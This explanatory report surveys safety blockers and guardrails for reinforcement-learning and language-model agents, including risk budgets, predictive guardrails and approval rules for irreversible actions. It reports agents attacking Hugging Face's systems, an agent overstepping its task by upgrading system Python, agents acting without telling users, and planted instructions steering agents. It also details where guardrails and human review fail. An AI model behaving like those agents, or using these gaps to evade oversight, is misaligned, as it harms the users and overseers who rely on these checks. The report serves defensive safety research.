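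In an endless run, the allowances must shrink toward zero so that their total stays finite. If the first is half the total, the second a quarter and so on, the twentieth is less than a millionth of the total. The allowances can also shrink more slowly than this. An agent that takes no risk early on cannot save its allowance for later, although it could with the 2025 method.

*ProSh* (2025) attaches a budget to each state without needing a known model, but the budget limits the expected discounted cost, so later harms count less. Discounting therefore has some of the same weakness as a short window. *RECREG* avoids this by training its backup policy with a cost that doesn't depend on when the harm occurs.

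### Why a blocker cannot permit every safe policy

A blocker that allows no risk can permit every policy that meets its standard and stop all others. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general if the blocker allows some risk.

The proof uses a system with five states, which we can picture as a building with two rooms. A coin toss sends the agent to the left or right room. Each room has a lever that always causes disaster when pulled. The limit on the total risk is 50%. An agent that would pull only the left lever, or only the right one, has a 50% chance of causing disaster, which is within the limit. An agent that would pull the lever in whichever room it enters is certain to cause disaster.

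When an agent in the left room reaches for the lever, the blocker cannot detect what the agent would have done in the right room. If the blocker permits the left lever, it must forbid the right one to stay within the limit, which interferes with the agent that would pull only the right lever. If it forbids the left lever, it interferes with the agent that would pull only the left one.

A risk budget avoids this problem by making the agent commit before the coin toss. The agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, and the blocker then enforces that choice. The blocker in Heck's proof receives only the agent's history and proposed action, so it has no such commitment to enforce.

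Heck and colleagues also tried blockers that make an assumption about how the agent would have acted in the room it did not enter. An optimistic blocker assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It permits every safe policy but cannot guarantee that the limit holds. A pessimistic blocker assumes the riskiest behavior. It guarantees that the limit holds, but in tests it permitted only the actions that a zero-risk blocker would.

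Their more practical blocker starts by allowing no risk and learns from records of earlier runs. It adds an action to the permitted list only if every combination of permitted actions would still stay within the limit. The online version updates the list only between runs. If it updated the list during a run, it could permit the left lever whenever the agent was in the left room and the right lever whenever the agent was in the right room, and the total risk would be 100%.

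### When the probabilities are estimates

All these guarantees depend on correct probabilities, which a designer usually has to estimate. If an agent has tried an action 1,000 times without harm, a standard 95% confidence interval still includes a risk of up to 0.37% per attempt. An action with that risk, repeated 100 times per run, would cause harm in about 31% of runs. To show that 100 repetitions carry a total risk of at most 1%, the designer would need about 37,000 trials without harm. The data needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

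Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each probability a range and apply the risk budget to the worst values in that range. They prove that the blocker permits only policies that are safe for all values in the ranges, and that it can permit every such policy. If the true probabilities lie inside the ranges, the real system also stays within the risk budget. Under some further conditions, the agent's best reward approaches the best achievable as the ranges narrow.

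The researchers tested this on two versions each of three tasks, including Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Blockers that used a single best estimate of each probability often exceeded the limit when there were few samples. The robust blockers stayed within it, but the agent earned less reward when data was scarce, and with too few samples the researchers could not build these blockers at all. The safety test covered only 45 episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. An agent with a 2% risk of a violation per episode would have a 40% chance of completing all 45 without one, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the test.

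The adaptive blocker mentioned earlier can use either end of the estimated range for an action's risk. If the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust version blocks the action and the optimistic version permits it. Blocking is safer at that moment, but it may stop the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range.

### Worst-case and probabilistic standards compared

A worst-case blocker treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a likely one. It needs only the set of possible outcomes, and in a finite system its horizon is $H^*+1$. If the blocker instead limits total risk, its horizon is the whole run, and the designer needs probabilities for all of it, although the blocker can do most of the calculation in advance.

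This leaves the agent more freedom. Heck and colleagues measured the benefit in four simulated tasks, using an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. The limit on the total chance of harm was 20%. The table gives the chance of harm with each blocker, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the blocker permitted.

| Task | No blocker | Worst-case blocker | Local threshold | Total limit, built from records |
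|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

In the corridor, the agent stayed within the risk limit without any blocker, yet the worst-case blocker stopped 98% of its actions. The local threshold did well on the large drone map, but in two tasks it allowed every action and the agent exceeded the limit. The blocker built from records kept the total risk within the limit in all four tasks.

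In each of these tasks, some policy could avoid harm with certainty, so the worst-case blocker always had a safe action to permit. In a system like the machine at the start of this section, there would be no such action. How much extra freedom a probabilistic limit gives also depends on the agent. When an agent on the small drone map chose its actions at random, the blocker built from records permitted 72% of them, the same share as the worst-case blocker.

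## How far ahead must a blocker look when an AI agent acts through software?

An AI agent that acts through software is a language model connected to tools. It can send emails, edit files, run code and buy things without a person carrying out each step. Its actions can keep having effects after someone halts it, so each quantity in the stopping formulas has a rough counterpart in software, even though the agent has no mass or stopping distance.

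| Moving machine | Software agent |
|---|---|
| Speed | Actions per minute, multiplied by the number of agents running at once |
| Reaction latency | Time to notice a problem, decide what to do and revoke the agents' access |
| Inertia | Whatever continues after the agents stop, such as sent messages, queued jobs and published code |
| Braking | Canceling, undoing or repairing those effects |

If $n$ agents each take $r$ actions per minute and the latency is $\tau$ minutes, the agents take $rn\tau$ actions before anyone can stop them. At 20 actions a minute, one agent takes 600 unreviewed actions during a 30-minute review, and 50 agents take 30,000.

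Doubling a software agent's speed only doubles the number of unreviewed actions, because a fast agent halts as quickly as a slow one. A car's braking distance, by contrast, quadruples when its speed doubles. The number of unreviewed actions grows faster if agents can start more agents, just as a car travels farther if it accelerates while the blocker is reacting. If the 50 agents double in number every 10 minutes, 50 work for the first 10 minutes, 100 for the next 10 and 200 for the last 10, and together they take 70,000 actions.

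Most of these actions may be harmless or easy to reverse. But if one in 1,000 of the original 30,000 actions sends a message to an outsider, 30 messages will have gone out before the review ends, and halting the agents will not unsend them.

Real delays can be much longer than 30 minutes. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after it began. At 20 actions a minute, a single agent running for nine days would take about 259,000 actions.

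### Where the comparison fails

An engineer can calculate a car's stopping distance because the brakes have a known minimum strength, but software has no equivalent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those that can only be compensated for with some effort or loss, and those that cannot even be compensated for. Once an agent has acted, a better model or planner cannot make the action easier to undo. Only different tools can, such as ones with a cancel function. The ability to reverse an action therefore depends on the tool, and for a delivered email it is close to zero.

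The backward calculation of $H^*$, the longest doomed time, also needs a list of states, and nobody has one for a computer connected to the internet. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of the Python programming language to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system. To recognize the upgrade as a decisive action, a blocker would have to know about programs that are not shown on the screen.

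Harm can also depend on what other people do. An email quoting the wrong price costs nothing until a customer accepts it, which may happen in a minute, in a month or never. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested a small version of this problem. Their blocker could only give written advice to another language model that was driving a simulated car. The researchers told the blocker which way the car should go, so it only had to word the advice well. The driver reached the goal safely in 64% of runs with the advice and 45% without it. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the figures were 42% and 26%. The blocker therefore failed in most runs with this driver despite having the right answer, because the outcome depended on whether the driver listened.

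### Learning when recovery is still possible

Blockers for language-model agents are usually called guardrails. Many check only whether the proposed action looks harmful by itself, but several newer ones also try to predict what will happen afterward.

ReGuard, which Pandya and colleagues built, is the most similar to the blockers in earlier sections. It learns from simulated runs to estimate how close the agent will come to failure if the agent does its best to avoid failure from now on. If ReGuard estimates that failure would be unavoidable after the proposed action, it substitutes an action from a recovery policy that it learned at the same time. It examines one action at a time while running, because the estimate already covers what comes later.

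In the main test, a language model steered a car around obstacles using only a written description of the scene. When ReGuard's recovery policy drove the whole way, it reached the goal in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a version that received the car's exact position. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached it in 40%.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a guardrail to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. When it detected one, it stopped the simulation, so the car rarely crashed but reached the goal no more often than with no guardrail. The researchers then gave this guardrail a recovery policy that had succeeded in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way. The success rate still did not rise substantially, because the guardrail switched to the policy only when a crash was about to happen, which was often too late. This is good evidence that delayed harm is also a problem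 for language-model agents, at least in a simple physical task.

ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It identified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy went on to fail.

In a second test, a shopping agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. Removing a cheap item first can be a decisive action several steps before checkout, because the four remaining removals may not be enough. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o matched ReGuard without any special training, so this test provides little evidence about the method's value.

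ReGuard could learn from delayed harm because a simulator played each run to its end and returned the outcome. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks software agents perform still lack reliable simulators of this kind.

### Estimating risk from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, avoids choosing a horizon. Its blocker describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often each state followed each other state in recorded runs, and uses these frequencies to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. If the chance of staying safe falls below a limit, the blocker adds a warning to the agent's instructions or halts the agent.

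The researchers tested the blocker on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini controlling the agent. Warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as usual. The strictest version, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behavior by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

Wang and colleagues measured how early the warnings came in a driving system that does not use a language model. In one scenario that ended in a collision, the average warning came 0.34 seconds ahead when the blocker required a 30% chance of staying safe, and almost 24 seconds ahead when it required 70%. The car did not necessarily need 24 seconds to avoid the crash, because the calculation assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs. Like a simulation of the agent's policy, it can therefore give warnings earlier than needed.

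### Asking a language model what will happen

For an agent that works through ordinary computer screens, recording every kind of situation in advance is impractical. SafePred instead uses a second language model to predict the consequences of each proposed action. The model describes how the screen will change and then, in a few sentences, how the action will affect the rest of the task. It does not simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when conditions can change at any point. SafePred compares the predictions with a list of safety rules, and if they indicate a violation, the agent must propose a different action.

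With a guardrail, the agent, based on GPT-4o, obeyed the rules in 99% of tasks on the OS-Harm benchmark, compared with 87% without one. It also completed more tasks, 35% instead of 22%, but each task took about three times as long.

There is less evidence about delayed harm than these totals suggest. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk, and the agent already obeyed the rules in 41 of them with no guardrail. With SafePred, it obeyed them in all 44. It did the same with a general safety instruction, but then completed almost none of the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly measure immediate violations and do not model harm that arrives late or builds up.

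Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the same general design with newer models. The table compares agents without a guardrail to agents whose checked actions had to pass a predictive guardrail. The first two measures are scores out of 100 on office-style computer work, and the last is the share of simulated household tasks agents completed with confirmed safety.

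| Agent | Safety score, without and with | Task completion, without and with | Household tasks completed safely, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 | 23.0%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 | 20.4%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 | 28.3%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 | 27.5%, 26.0% |

The guardrail improved every safety score on computer work, but the models had to process about six times as much text as usual. In the household tasks, it clearly helped only one of the four agents.

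To test how far ahead the predictions were reliable, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asked whether a particular later action would break a rule. That action ranged from the first one ahead, which was the proposed action, to the sixth. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Most actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time while missing many of the risky ones. Some models' detection improved again at longer horizons.

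This test is harder in one way than a blocker's real task, because the model must predict what the agent will do next as well as what would be dangerous. A blocker that searches for any escape only needs to know whether a safe continuation exists. The result is therefore evidence mainly against guardrails that try to predict the agent's behavior.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the prediction with a real trial, running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system and checking the outcome before allowing it. With the Qwen agent, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. As with the gas turbine, accurate knowledge of the next step was not enough.

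A high safety score can also be misleading, because an agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule. When the researchers reversed the guardrail's judgments, so that it tended to block safe actions and permit risky ones, the safety score rose to 90.1 while task completion fell to 13.7.

### Asking before any step that cannot be undone

A blocker can avoid most of this forecasting by requiring a person's approval for every irreversible step. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page goes ahead without approval, uploading a file requires the user's approval, and a language model judges whether to ask before clicking a button. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that instead gives each action a graded reversibility score and, before anyone approves the action, shows the steps that would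 reverse it.

This rule creates a rough invariant set. If the system starts in a safe state and the agent can take only reversible actions by itself, the blocker can always return the system to its starting state by undoing the actions in reverse order. Undoing is the backup policy, and the states from which it works form the set. The blocker has to look only one step ahead, to check that the system could still be returned to its starting state after the proposed action. It does not need to know how many steps later harm would otherwise occur.

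But someone still has to notice the problem and use the undo before it expires. If the undo stays available for a time $W$, it must satisfy

$$W \geq t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{undo}}.$$

If a recycling bin keeps deleted files for seven days, a file that nobody misses until the ninth day can't be recovered. Undoing actions also takes time. Reversing 600 actions at 20 a minute takes half an hour, and any damage the changed system does in the meantime may be permanent.

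*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A message to an outsider fails the third condition as soon as it arrives, even if the agent can delete it afterward.

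The researchers sorted 536 tools into five classes. Their blocker asks for approval in the top three, which contain 172 tools, and treats unrecognized tools as irreversible. The labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original ones, and most of the rest were stricter. The boundary of the rough invariant set therefore depends partly on judgment, unlike the boundary for a car with known brakes.

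### Harms made of undoable steps

Actions that can each be undone alone may be irreversible together. Suppose an agent has a file and a backup. If it deletes the file, it can restore it from the backup, and if it deletes the backup, it can copy the file again. A blocker that labeled both deletions reversible in advance would permit both, and the file would be lost. A blocker would catch the second deletion, which makes the loss permanent, by checking whether it can be undone in the current state, when the other copy is already gone.

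Waghmare and Sufi found a real example in Git, a program that records versions of files. An agent can usually reverse a commit, which saves a new version. But if it commits partway through merging two sets of changes, the documented undo does not restore the unfinished merge, so the original label, which called commits exactly undoable, was wrong in that case.

Other people's changes can make an agent's action harmful to undo, even if the agent does nothing more. In the same experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that a simulated colleague had made in the meantime. Deleting a database table that an agent had created returned the database to its original state, but also removed a row someone else had added later. A method that merged the two sets of changes preserved both when they affected different paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

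Some harmful combinations of actions change nothing until the last step. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and opening a web page seems harmless, but the request for the page can carry information from the file to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi's blocker therefore keeps a record of the session. Once the agent has read any data, the blocker treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list.

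They applied this rule to recorded runs in which outsiders had planted malicious instructions for the agent. In 29 of these, they could identify the action that served the attacker's goal. The rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval for every change. All 11 extra cases depended on counting web visits as possible leaks. Nobody reran the agents with the blocker in place, so the result doesn't measure how much harm it would have prevented.

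Being able to undo an action may also change how agents behave. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests on 13 agents, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one. In one test, four of the agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted, and an undo is of little use to a user who doesn't know about the action.

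### Which design needs less foresight?

A guardrail that predicts consequences permits any harm it fails to foresee. An approval rule does not have to foresee the harm if its labels are right and it takes the current state into account, but it stops many harmless actions. The tradeoff is much like the one between plain lookahead and lookahead with a safe end condition. On present evidence, an approval rule seems more likely to stop harms that arrive after hundreds of steps, because no predictive guardrail for software work has been shown to detect them.

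The drawback is the number of approval requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's 1,209 ordinary runs, the session rule would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or about 22%, which was only nine more than the simpler rule. At the same rate, 50 agents each taking 20 actions a minute would generate about 217 requests a minute, enough to occupy 36 people if each decision took 10 seconds. Software agents, unlike cars, can usually wait, so a single reviewer could handle the requests if the agents ran at about one thirty-sixth of their normal speed. Reviewers under that pressure might start approving requests without reading them, and the set would then provide no protection.

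Designers can reduce the number of questions by changing the tools, as *Revisable by Design* recommends. For example, an email system could hold every message the agents write for 45 minutes before delivering it. If a review takes 30 minutes and canceling a message takes another 5, any email can still be canceled after its review, and the agents can keep writing while they wait.
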